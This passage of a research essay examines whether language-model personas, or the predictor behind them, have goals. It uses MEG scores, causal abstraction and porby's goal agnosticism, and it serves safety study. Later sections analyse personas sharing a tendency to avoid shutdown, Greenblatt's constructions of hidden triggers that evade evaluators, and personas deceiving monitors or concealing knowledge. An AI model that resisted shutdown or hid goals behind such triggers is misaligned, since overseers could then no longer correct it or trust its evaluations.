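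The boundary determines what belongs to the system. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holds a stick that we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The choice affects which policy is optimal, among other important things. In a language model, if the boundary encloses only the predictor, the system outputs the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and something outside it picks Mira's door. If the boundary also encloses the program that draws the word, the choice of door happens inside the system.

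An observer needs a set of causal variables to decide whether a system is the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to act, but we don't usually say that a wall acts when a wrecking ball knocks it over, because the energy came from elsewhere. Abel and colleagues rely here on Kenton and colleagues' finding that the variables in a causal model determine which agents appear in it.

Attributing goals to a system requires a way to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones. Otherwise, a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A utility function that assigns zero to everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Researchers rule out such cases with a preference for simple goals, for example, or with the principle of maximum entropy, which MEG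 uses.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A fixed policy adapts in the sense that its output varies with its input, but not in the sense that its output for a given input ever changes. This is why Mira adapts to an announced swap while the predictor that generates her does not.

Abel and colleagues describe these commitments as arbitrary, but their argument supports a weaker claim. For the source of action, they claim only that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not. All plausible frames could still give the same answer for some systems, and there could be good reasons to prefer one frame where the answers differ. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance.

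### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself. They support this partly with variations on the mouse example that MacDermott and colleagues use to explain MEG.

In one variation, the grid has no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that a behavioural definition would count any agent as directed towards anything outside its influence. MEG avoids this, because under its theorem about influence every such agent scores zero. In a footnote, Rajcic and Søgaard respond that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours would be equally goal-directed. This is true, but it does little to weaken MEG as a measure of evidence, because if no behaviour could be evidence of a wish for cheese, every behaviour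 should score zero.

Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. The stone has only one option, so the theorem on bounds caps its MEG at ln 1, which is zero.

The third variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the theorem about influence applies, because the mouse's choice leads to different states along the way. If the only target variable is where the mouse ends up, all policies have the same expected utility, so the score is zero. If the route is also a target variable, a mouse that always goes left scores ln 2, or 0.69, because a preference for the left-hand route predicts its choice perfectly. MEG is well defined in both cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard maintain that the observer has to decide what counts as a result.

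Their question about the level of detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, may want to eat it now or later, or may only want to stop being hungry. MEG cannot always separate such goals, because a system's score for an intermediate step is at least as high as its score for the result that step leads to. An experimenter could narrow the possibilities by offering the mouse bread, or by writing stories in which Mira knows that the key no longer opens anything. No finite series of experiments would exclude every finer description of the goal, but observers face the same problem when they attribute goals to people.

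A single-agent measure is also hard to apply when agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that move at the same time, each able to observe the other's decision. The causal graph then contains a loop, and the usual calculations no longer work. Separate time steps would remove the loop, but if the mice compete for the cheese, each must still guess what the other will do. Game theory offers methods for this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could avoid some of this computation by treating the other mouse's actual policy as part of the environment. The score would then describe how one mouse behaves given the other's current strategy, but not how it would respond if that strategy changed.

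Looking inside the system may not solve the problem either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two classification tasks, and trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for the weights to identify it. This is weak evidence about language models, because a classification task is a goal only in a loose sense and the classifiers worked from raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the type of classifier might explain the failure, although both types they tried gave the same result.

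They still accept that the measures can serve as useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings. MacDermott and colleagues already describe MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides about a system's goals. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether this evidence concerns something that exists independently of the observer's model.

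### Relative verdicts and unequal frames

The thermometer example supports the claim that a verdict about agency is relative to a frame. But the actor-critic example counts against the further claim that all frames are equally good, because experiments contradict one of the diagrams.

The same distinction applies to causes in general. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) describes a road accident that a traffic engineer blames on the design of the road, an educator on poor driver training, a sociologist on a nearby pub, and a psychologist on the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can represent each one. But the paper adds that modellers must be able to justify their choices.

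Kenton and colleagues give several conditions that good variables should meet:

- They represent things we care about, either because an agent could use them to influence the world or because they might matter in themselves.
- It is clear how to measure and how to set each variable and its mechanism.
- The possible values of a variable cover all cases and exclude each other.
- Variables are logically independent, so no value of one rules out a value of another by definition.

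The third condition requires a small correction to the two-door game. A real predictor would give some probability to words other than "left" and "right", so the variable for Mira's choice needs a third value to cover all other words.

The more important requirement is that the variables be logically independent, so that each can be set separately. When a language model writes a story about Mira, the predictor's probabilities for the next word are Mira's policy. Nobody could set the predictor's probability for the left door to 0.8 and Mira's to 0.5. The two therefore can't be separate variables in one causal model, and no experiment could show that one rather than the other made her go left. In generated text, the predictor and the persona belong to different descriptions of the same choice and are not rival causes of it. In pre-training, both can appear in one causal model, because the choice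 in an author's document is separate from the predictor's probabilities for it.

Variables also cause trouble when there are several ways to set them. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease. The effect of raising the total depends on which kind has increased. "Determination" would be a similarly poor variable for the two-door game. Suppose more determined characters get what they want 90% of the time instead of 80%. Greater determination then raises the chance of getting the key from 80% to 90% in Mira's stories and lowers it from 20% to 10% in Ned's. An experimenter who made "the characters" more determined could find either effect, or none.

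### Choosing the level of description

These conditions exclude some variables but still allow descriptions at many levels. One could explain why Mira went left by listing every weight in the network, by saying that she wanted the key and it was on the left, or by saying that something made her do it. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory of causation can explain why the middle answer seems best.

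In Jim Woodward's *interventionist* account, a causal explanation identifies changes that would have led to a different result. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, objects that this account puts no effective limits on the choice of variables, so it either gives no reason to prefer high-level explanations or favours explanations that are too abstract. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, defends the account by arguing that moderately abstract explanations are best because they are the most useful for identifying interventions that would have changed the result.

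The persona is the better explanation of Mira's choice by Blanchard's standard. From her wish and the key's location, we can tell that she would have gone right if the key had been there or if she had wanted to avoid it. A list of weights contains enough information to work this out, but it doesn't show which differences matter. Saying that something made her do it is too vague to identify any particular change. If we want to know why a retrained model's Mira behaves differently in response to the same prompt, the predictor and its training process are the better explanation by the same standard.

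*A Model Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* argues that scientists should justify their variables by the measurements, data and modelling methods available to them. An outside user of a commercial model may have only prompts and replies to work with, while the developers can also study the weights and the training text. The two could therefore reach different conclusions about which level is the agent, and each could have good reasons for their choice of variables.

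Removing the relativity by calling a system an agent whenever at least one frame reveals an agent in it would count far too many systems as agents, because MEG finds a goal in any fixed behaviour if the target variables include the system's own actions. Philosophers have considered a similar definition for causation, under which one thing causes another if it does so relative to some set of variables. Parkkinen (2022), in *Variable relativity of causation is good*, concludes that the interventionist concept of causation should stay relative to variables.

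A relative verdict can still be right or wrong, because our purpose determines what we want to predict but not which frame predicts it well. Suppose we want to predict whether Mira will get the key after an announced swap. A frame that includes her wish correctly predicts that she will succeed 80% of the time, while a frame that pools her stories with Ned's incorrectly predicts 50%.

### Testing whether a persona is a legitimate variable

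*Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether a persona's wish corresponds to anything in the network's computation or is only a convenient summary of the text. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as a relation between a detailed causal model and a simpler one. A map translates the detailed model's variables into the simpler model's variables, and interventions at the two levels have to give consistent results. The detailed model is unavailable in many sciences, but it is completely known for a neural network, so researchers can intervene on it directly.

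*Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows how to construct a simpler model from a network by leaving out variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. To get from a language model to Mira, we would leave out most of the network's internal activity, combine the words of a sentence into one choice, and treat different phrases for "left" as the same value. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) likewise adds a variable for the meaning of an agent's action. Without it, an experimenter who asks what the agent would have done in other circumstances might mistake a change of wording for a change of action.

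For the two-door game, the simpler model has three variables: the character's wish, the key's location and the chosen door. A character who wants the key chooses its door, and one who wants to avoid it chooses the other. To test this model, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Propose which part of the network's internal activity represents the wish.
2. Run the network on a story about Mira with the key on the left, and on a story about Ned.
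3. Copy the activity that represents the wish from Ned's run into Mira's, and leave the rest of her run as it was.
4. Check whether the most likely next word changes from "left" to "right", as the simpler model predicts.

The researcher repeats this for many pairs of stories. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of cases in which the network and the simpler model give the same output. A high accuracy is not always impressive. If the researcher pairs the stories at random, half of the pairs have two characters with the same wish, and the simpler model predicts no change for them. Copying activity unrelated to the wish would still give an accuracy of 50%. The measure also uses only the most likely word, so it can't distinguish a Mira who finds the key 80% of the time from one who always does. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that the measure compares only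 final outputs and does not check the simpler model's variables, mechanisms or causal graph.

A deeper problem is that the test can be too easy to pass. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if there are no limits on the map, any neural network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs always produce different internal states. They also demonstrate this on untrained language models with random weights, using the task of working out which person named in a sentence receives something. With sufficiently complex maps, the models matched an algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy, although they could not do the task.

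By this standard, even an untrained network could contain Mira's wish. Goals about a model's own text raise a similar difficulty, because a flexible enough utility function fits any behaviour. Many researchers avoid the problem with maps by allowing only linear ones, but these would miss any information a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. However, they found that the map needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. A researcher could therefore compare a trained model with an untrained copy. If a simple map finds Mira's wish only in the trained model, the wish is probably part of what the network learned to compute. If both models need an equally complex map, the map itself is probably computing the wish.

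## Whether a persona's agency counts against a goal-agnostic predictor

Even if a trained network represents Mira's wish for the key, the network itself may not want anything. Some hopes for safe AI depend on this difference. If a predictor has no goal in the outside world, developers could use its abilities without first having to give a powerful goal-directed system exactly the right goal.

### Two conditions for goal agnosticism

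The pseudonymous AI safety researcher porby (2023), in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, calls a system *goal-agnostic* if it meets two conditions:

- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimiser with incorrigible preferences about the outside world. An optimiser searches for ways to bring about some result, and its preferences are incorrigible if it would resist correction.
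- Nobody can describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences that hold whatever the prompt says. It is best described as a coherent agent whose utility depends only on which output it gives for each input.

porby uses "negligible" to mean a probability far below 0.1%, closer to the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, a short code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the text.

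A thought experiment shows why the definition needs both conditions. A system contains two bots and a switch that selects which one runs. InertBot does nothing, and DevilBot writes whatever would lead to the worst possible outcomes. The combined system has no unconditional preferences, because turning it on doesn't necessarily run a bot that cares about the world. But setting the switch at random runs DevilBot half the time, and porby warns that DevilBot probably wouldn't let anyone switch it back.

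Each prompt to a language model corresponds to one position of the switch. porby imagines 10^500 positions, only one of which produces DevilBot. A story about DevilBot would not count as producing it, because the text itself has to be the work of a capable agent that pursues harm.

Chess is a less extreme case. If a predictor has learned from games at many levels of skill, a prompt that implies a very strong player leads it to predict very strong moves, and it can beat people. porby accepts that the simulated player has something like a preference about the board, but contrasts it with a machine of unlimited computing power that looks for the actions with the lowest chance of losing to a human and considers nothing else. Both would win, but porby expects drastic side effects only from the unlimited search. The simulated player plays roughly as a strong human would, because the predictor's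 training text never implied that a chess player sacrifices everything else to winning.

### Drawing a box around the system

These judgements depend on what we count as the system. In the discussion below the FAQ, porby recommends drawing a box around the agent being considered. A box around the training process contains something with a preference about the outside world, because the process pushes the network's weights towards particular values. The trained model may be goal-agnostic even if one of its characters is not. Similarly, a thermostat is goal-agnostic in an uninteresting sense, but a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not.

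porby therefore does not claim that personas lack goals. A character that somebody builds on a goal-agnostic predictor is, as porby puts it, "almost certainly not going to be well-described as goal agnostic itself". Nor does porby consider such characters safe in general: strong optimisation of a character with arbitrary goals would probably end badly without exceptional care.

From these commitments we can assemble an argument that the agency of personas is compatible with a goal-agnostic predictor:

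1. Goal agnosticism is a property of the predictor.
2. Any preferences about the world that we attribute to the predictor depend on the prompt.
3. A persona has its preferences only under the prompts that produce it, so they are not unconditional preferences of the predictor.

The argument works in the two-door game. The predictor's MEG towards the key is zero when there are as many stories about Mira as about Ned, so Mira's wish for the key is no evidence that the predictor has the same goal.

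However, the premises are of different kinds. Premise 1 is a choice of boundary that an observer is free to make, but the conclusion then applies only to what is inside it. Premise 2 is a claim about a particular trained network and could be false. Premise 3 fails if all personas share a preference, because a preference that appears under every prompt is unconditional, even if each persona has it for its own reasons.

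### Can behaviour show that a preference is conditional?

We can describe any agent as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Mira wants the key, but we could also describe her as following one rule when the key is on the left and another when it is on the right, without mentioning what she wants. If such a description were enough to make an agent goal-agnostic, every agent, including DevilBot, would qualify.

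porby agrees and reverses the test: a system is at least weakly goal-agnostic if no unconditional description fits it. Mira fails because the wish for the key fits her as well as the two rules do. The predictor passes with respect to the key, because no single attitude to the key fits both Mira and Ned.

A preference can be outweighed without becoming conditional. In porby's example, someone slightly dislikes bread (−1), likes cheese (100) and loves garlic (1,000). Offered cheese or garlic bread, this person takes the garlic bread, worth 999, but still dislikes bread as much as before. Similarly, a model that accepts being shut down when its prompt tells it to may have no preference about shutdown under that prompt, or it may prefer to avoid shutdown but prefer obedience more. Its reply could be the same in both cases, but only the first is compatible with goal agnosticism.

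Behaviour can also fail to reveal what a preference is about. In *One path to coherence*, porby considers an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It will pay a little for each swap until it is back where it started, with less money. These preferences make no sense if they are about the world. But suppose the agent instead values certain outputs given certain inputs: asking for A when it has B, for B when it has C, and for C when it has A. It makes the same trades and is coherent, because it doesn't care about the money. porby similarly describes an ideal predictor as indifferent to whether the people in its text gain or lose money.

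The prompt is also part of the world, since somebody types it. We could therefore rewrite the predictor's conditional preferences as one unconditional preference about pairs of prompts and outcomes, as in the MEG calculation that included the name in the prompt. Whether the predictor has an unconditional preference then depends on whether we count the prompt as part of the outside world.

One test of which description fits is whether the system would try to influence its prompts. Suppose a third character succeeds in 95% of games, while Mira succeeds in 80%. A system that valued the pairs would have a reason to bring about prompts about the third character, since it would do better with them, but a system that merely responds to each prompt would have no such reason. Similarly, porby distinguishes a system that performs Bayesian inference from one that wants to perform it. The second might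 try to do as much inference as possible and, in the extreme case, would use up the universe to do it. According to porby, this instrumental behaviour is the observable difference.

Behaviour can therefore provide evidence, but only where the system can affect its prompts, which it never can in pre-training. Also, no finite set of tests can rule out that a model responds conditionally in every tested situation but acts on a fixed goal in another.

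### Why training might keep preferences conditional

porby's case rests on the training process as well as on behaviour. Suppose developers train a predictor on ordinary chess and on antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the antichess player's preferences leak into an ordinary game, the predictor makes a bad prediction, and training weakens the leak. In an antichess game the same preferences produce good predictions, so training strengthens them there. porby concludes that reducing the prediction loss pushes each character's values to become conditional.

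The same pressure exists in the two-door game. If Mira's wish leaked into Ned's stories and raised his probability of choosing the key's door from 0.2 to 0.3, the average loss on his choices would rise from 0.50 to 0.53. Training would reduce the loss by removing the leak.

More varied training text makes the argument stronger, because each added agent can only shrink the set of preferences that all the agents share. Once the text includes computer programs and data from physical experiments, almost no shared preferences remain. porby also accepts that a predictor trained only to imitate one particular human would not be goal-agnostic, because that human has unconditional preferences. A predictor of all humans would not strictly be goal-agnostic either if it turned out to have some values that everybody shares, although porby would be fairly comfortable with that exception.

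The argument has two gaps. Training corrects a leaked preference only where the characters differ on it, so it doesn't correct one that nearly all of them share. It also corrects leaks only on the kinds of text that the model sees in training. On very different text, porby expects predictions to become noise, with perhaps some scattered agents that have no reason to share goals. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about how networks behave and doesn't follow from the loss function.

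### Nobody uses a predictor without a prompt

A deployed system contains a predictor, a prompt, a program that samples tokens and often some tools. Any harm it causes comes from all of these together, so one component's lack of goals is little reassurance. In the discussion of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one participant argued that language models want things when they have suitable training and prompts, especially inside software that keeps them working on a task. On this view, wanting is a matter of degree, and the combined system wants things to a considerable degree.

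porby concedes most of this. As *One path to coherence* notes, a program that calls an ideal predictor in a loop is another agent. If people or markets select among such programs, dangerous ones could spread even though the model inside remained perfectly goal-agnostic.

porby's reply is that the source of a capability still matters, because it affects how people can direct it. Two systems that perform one task equally well may behave very differently elsewhere. A powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong goal causes trouble as soon as somebody turns it on. A goal-agnostic predictor can also be made to do terrible things, but somebody has to make it do them. In the meantime, users can rely on its knowledge of people to fill the gaps in a vague request, such as a request for advice about a family quarrel, for which nobody could write down a complete utility function.

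porby sees advantages for oversight too. A goal-agnostic model has no motive to disguise its internal workings, so researchers who inspect the network are not up against an opponent. Independent monitors that stop the system when its output looks wrong have an easier job for the same reason.

These advantages are weaker when the persona itself is adversarial. The FAQ concedes in a footnote that if someone freely runs a very strong deceptive character, having nothing hidden in the weights will not help much. The character could try to deceive the monitors even if the predictor has no goal of doing so.

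The first condition of the definition also gives less protection in practice than it seems to, because it concerns random samples and people do not choose prompts at random. They look for prompts that produce characters capable of finishing difficult tasks, and keep the ones that work. porby acknowledges that the definition sets no minimum difficulty for deliberately obtaining a dangerous agent. In 2023 porby put the probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse.

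The user does not fully control the prompt either, because everything the persona writes becomes part of the context for the next word. In *Clement Dumas's Shortform*, Dumas recalls an anecdote from janus about stories generated by base models. A character introduces a magic book, declares that whatever it contains will influence the story, and writes in it. The words do influence the story, because the predictor conditions on them like any other text. A persona can therefore help maintain the conditions under which it exists, much as DevilBot might keep control of the switch.

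A system without goals can also do damage that nobody wanted. One reader of the FAQ worried about a model with enormous technical ability that does not work out the consequences of its own actions. Such a model could set off something irreversible that served neither its users nor itself. porby classifies this as accidental misuse by humans, who should have used the predictor to build a more careful character.

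None of this refutes the compatibility argument, which is about the predictor alone. But judging whether a deployed assistant is safe requires considering the persona as well as the predictor.

### Sub-goals that many personas share

Characters with opposed goals may still need the same thing. Suppose the door without the key now hides a coin, and a new character, Cora, wants the coin as much as Mira wants the key. Before choosing a door, each character can choose to end the game, but then gets nothing. With equal numbers of stories about Mira and Cora, the predictor scores zero towards the key because their choices of door cancel out. But both have a reason to keep playing. If each continues with probability 0.8, the predictor scores 0.19 towards continuing the game, even when the target variables leave out the character's name.

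Ned is different. He only wants not to have the key, so ending the game suits him perfectly.

AI safety researchers worry about shutdown for the same reason: a system that somebody switches off can no longer pursue most goals. Suppose that 90% of personas choose to avoid shutdown with probability 0.8 when the text gives them the choice. The other 10% have aims more like Ned's and avoid it with probability 0.2. These numbers are again stipulations, not measurements. Over all prompts, the probability of avoiding shutdown is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the only target variable is whether shutdown happens, the best prediction is 0.74 for every prompt, and

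MEG = 0.74 ln 0.74 + 0.26 ln 0.26 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.12

A goal that does not depend on the prompt therefore predicts the predictor's output better than chance. Each choice multiplies the odds favouring this goal over random behaviour by about 1.13 on average, so twenty typical choices multiply them by about 11. The next table shows how the score depends on the share of personas that tend to avoid shutdown.

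| Share that tends to avoid shutdown | Chance of avoiding it over all prompts | MEG without the prompt as a target | MEG with the prompt as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

In the last row, the prompt adds no information, and avoiding shutdown is a fully unconditional preference. At a share of 90%, the prompt still improves the prediction, so the conditional description is still better. But the predictor now has a tendency before the prompt supplies any goal, since it gives avoiding shutdown a probability of 0.74 when the prompt leaves the character's aims completely open.

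When most stories are about Mira, the predictor appears to seek the key, but this tendency disappears once people ask for Ned as often as Mira. A sub-goal that the characters share is more robust. Balancing the prompts between Mira and Cora removes any overall tendency to seek the key, but both characters still want the game to continue.

The share of personas with a reason to avoid shutdown depends on their goals, but a simple count shows why it might be high. Suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and avoiding it leaves nine others possible. If every ranking of the ten outcomes is equally common among personas, only one in ten ranks the shutdown outcome first, and the other 90% have a reason to avoid shutdown.

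Earlier work showed that in fully observable environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves far more general results. The decision-maker need not behave optimally, only be *retargetable*, which means roughly that changing some parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. For a predictor, the prompt is such a parameter.

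In the comments on Turner's post about the paper, a reader asked how a useful language model could escape these theorems. A reply argued that a goal-agnostic foundation avoids the kind of disaster that follows automatically from optimisation, although someone could easily elicit power-seeking deliberately. Turner thinks the results are informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as the number of diamonds their decisions produce. This describes many personas better than it describes the predictor. But the score of 0.12 is an average over personas, so it can arise even if the predictor itself doesn't care about such things.

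The count of rankings assumes that all goals are equally common, but they are not equally common in human writing, which includes martyrs, loyal servants and people who are glad to stop work. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* questions more generally how much such theorems establish about artificial agents. The share of personas that avoid shutdown is an empirical question, and it could differ between models.

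Even a high share would not make all personas parts of one agent. Two people can both want to survive and still want different outcomes, since each cares about a different life. Mira wants her game to continue and has no interest in Cora's. The MEG calculation does not capture this difference because its target variable is whether the current character avoids shutdown, whichever character that is. The difference matters less when one event, such as a decision to withdraw the model, would stop many personas at once, because each would then have its own reason to favour the same outcome.

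This is a more serious problem for porby's second condition than for the first. Even a weak tendency to avoid shutdown in stories undermines the inference that characters with varied goals have no common preferences, because characters who share no final goals can still favour the same means. Such a tendency does not, however, amount to a dangerous optimiser.

### Critics of the simulator view

The compatibility argument takes from janus's *Simulators* the idea of a wide gap between a rule and the characters it generates. The idea has been controversial from the beginning. In the discussion of *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients*, a commenter disputing that there was any consensus recalled that Habryka had called the core thesis of *Simulators* wrong. Turner had given it some credit but thought that talk of models "simulating stuff" often creates a false sense of understanding.

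Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, would rather drop the word "simulator" and ask directly what the model would predict for the next token. Given the opening of a news item about the politician John McCain being seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub, a base model assigned a probability of about 90% to the text coming from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. Its prediction did not assume a single author or date. According to Greenblatt, a "simulation" is a probability distribution over all the processes that could have produced the text, and a "simulacrum" need not correspond to any one agent.

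Defenders replied that they had always understood simulation as covering a distribution over possible worlds that narrows as the text grows, which is close to the superposition of characters that Shanahan and colleagues describe. Another defender saw an advantage in the word "simulation", because talk of prediction leads people to ask confused questions, such as whether GPT is an agent that wants to minimise its loss. Greenblatt granted that the essay had probably improved people's thinking on average, and described the objection to the word as narrow and pedantic. *Conditioning Predictive Models* used "predictor" rather than "simulator" for many of the same reasons, according to one of its contributors.

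Other critics point to cases where the model does not behave as the supposed character would. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* (2023) describes a model writing reviews of non-existent films in the voices of famously truthful characters. A faithful simulation of such a character would presumably admit that it had never heard of the film, whereas a predictor writes a review because a review usually follows a request for one. Barnes, in *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs*, gives a similar example, in which a model answers questions about a blog post when the prompt contains only its title.

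The choice of word makes little difference to the compatibility argument, which requires that preferences depend on the prompt. That can be true of a predictor whether or not it simulates anything. The hallucinations matter more for claims about personas. If a character described as truthful invents a film review, its description is a poor guide to what it will do, and a goal written into a prompt may be equally poor. So an experimenter has to measure whether the character pursues the goal.

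Barnes also doubts that very capable models will remain pure simulators, which bears directly on premise 2. It may be fairly easy to distil a simulated agent into the model itself, and this might happen by accident. For example, a model could come to treat all text as the work of a language model that is trying to predict its training data as accurately as possible. This hypothesis might improve its predictions, because the model could then reason about what kind of text people include in training data. It would then simulate the same character whatever the prompt. Barnes considers this speculative and is unsure how much accuracy a model would gain from it.

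In a reply to Barnes, porby argued, much as janus does, that pre-training does not reward a model for steering the text towards words that are easier to predict. This argument does not address a model that predicts well because it has adopted a character who wants to predict well.

### A goal behind the personas

A model with a goal of its own could write personas as a means to that goal, as in the shoggoth view. Tests of the personas would not reveal the goal. Mira would still adapt to an announced swap and score 0.19 towards the key, because a convincing Mira would serve the model's goal as long as good predictions kept the model in use.

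Low training loss does not exclude this possibility, as two constructions by Greenblatt show. In the first, someone gives a language model a new token that never occurs in its training text. The altered model assigns this token a probability of 1% at every step and scales the other probabilities down by 1%. This adds only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, to the loss per token. But a generated text of 1,000 tokens contains the new token with probability 0.99996, and nothing in the training text constrains what the model does after producing it. Nearly every long generated text could therefore end in behaviour unrelated to human writing.

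The other construction does not increase the loss. Suppose that every document begins with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the next 30, which are random. A model can easily check whether the two parts match, but writing a matching pair one token at a time is extremely hard, so in a document the model generates, they will almost certainly not match. The model could use the mismatch as a sign that it is reading its own output, and do anything from then on, without making its predictions on real documents any worse.

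Greenblatt designed these models by hand, so they show what is possible at a low loss, not what training is likely to produce. In the first construction, a model with the lowest possible loss would not have the extra token. But every real model is imperfect, and one that predicts only slightly worse can generate very different text.

An evaluator who applies MEG to the predictor can still miss a hidden goal. Suppose a model writes the two-door game as usual unless the story contains a certain phrase, in which case the character always takes the door with the key. If one story in a thousand contains the phrase, and equal numbers of stories are about Mira and Ned, the character takes the door with the key 50.05% of the time, and MEG towards the key is about 0.0000005. In the stories with the phrase, it is 0.69. An evaluator who does not know the phrase would have little chance of noticing the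 goal.

A model can conceal what it knows without a hidden planner. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write a dishonest Alice, or to write Alice in general and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. In the second case, neither persona lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never receives the question. An evaluator can detect the deception only by comparing the model's answers across topics, which means testing the whole system.

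porby considers a deceptive planner unlikely to arise from predictive training. If an inappropriate goal develops before the system can recognise that it is in training, it makes predictions worse, and training removes it. Later, the system would have to predict just as well as before while also doing the extra work of keeping its goal hidden. The most probable route porby can think of begins with a general search procedure that the network uses for a large share of its predictions and that is very easy to point at other targets. Its target would then have to change from prediction to something else, with good predictions as a mere means, too quickly for training to push back. porby strongly doubts that any of this would happen.

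The reply depends on the dense feedback of pre-training, where every word in a document corrects the model. porby is more worried about heavy reinforcement learning with rare and distant rewards, because it leaves open how the model reaches the reward and what it comes to value on the way. Marks and colleagues report that developers substantially increased post-training during 2025. They expect further increases to create more opportunities for agency outside any persona, although in their experience the Assistant's character did not become a worse guide to behaviour that year.

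*Are we aligning the model or just its mask* points out that if there is no significant agency outside the persona, giving the persona good values could go a long way towards making the whole model safe. If there is such agency, training could improve the persona without changing the underlying goal. porby admits that small experiments cannot prove that future language models will be goal-agnostic, but looks for evidence that systems expected to be goal-agnostic are not. porby says that finding such evidence would be a "huge update".

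## Experiments that separate the model from the persona

Evidence against goal agnosticism would have to show that some preference stays the same when the persona changes. Researchers can look for such a preference by giving several models the same personas, removing a persona at the moment of a choice, or altering the network's internal activity. Nearly all of these experiments use post-trained models, so a model without an assigned persona still writes as the Assistant.

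### The same characters on different models

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a simulated social network whose members are all language models. They used five openly available models of similar size and 43 personas from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. The prompt contained the persona's name, its biography and up to five of its earlier posts, but did not identify the model. Each persona kept the same model throughout a run, but they rotated the assignments across 214 runs, so the same persona appeared on different models.

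They then asked how much of the variation in comments per post depends on the model and how much on the persona:

| Different models in the network | Variance explained by the model | Variance explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

In the four-model networks, the model still explained 32% of the variance in held-out data, while predictions based on the persona were less accurate than simply using the overall average.

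A classifier that used only words and short strings of letters also identified the model behind a post or comment with 92% accuracy, and with 90% accuracy for personas it had never seen. It identified the persona with 33% accuracy. These two figures are hard to compare directly, because a random guess would be right 20% of the time for five models but only 2.3% of the time for 43 personas. Relative to chance, the classifier was better at identifying the persona than the model.

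The comments measure how other agents react to a post, so they don't show what its writer wants. One model, gpt-oss-20b, attracted far more comments than the others and had a recognisable vocabulary, with phrases such as "audit trail" and "tamper evident". Once the analysis included the style and length of the posts, knowing the model and the persona added almost nothing. The study therefore shows that a persona does not hide the model's way of writing. But two models could describe Mira in very different prose and still send her to the same door, so a difference in style does not establish a difference in goals.

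### Removing the persona at the moment of choice

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared choices instead. They stopped each of 40 stories somewhat past the middle and had a language model play the main characters from there. Each persona included traits, relationships, memories, a long-term motivation and a current goal. A fixed set of other models determined the result of each action, so the rules of the world did not change with the model that played the characters.

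Zhang and colleagues reran 3,846 decisions without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model placed the actions chosen with and without the persona on a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose, and cross a line, such as by force or deception. It also judged from the persona's description which steps would suit the character, without seeing the action.

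On about three choices in four, the action the model chose without the persona already suited the character. The persona changed the result on fewer than one choice in five. On one choice in six, the persona called for persisting, but the model's default was to hold back. Only seven of 240 replayed stories ended with a goal achieved. Most often the characters kept their goals, avoided irreversible moves and waited. In interviews during the story, they scored between 87 and 96 out of 100 for consistency with their personas, so they had not forgotten them.

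Zhang and colleagues describe each choice as the product of two weights:

P(action | persona, story) ∝ q(action) × w(action)

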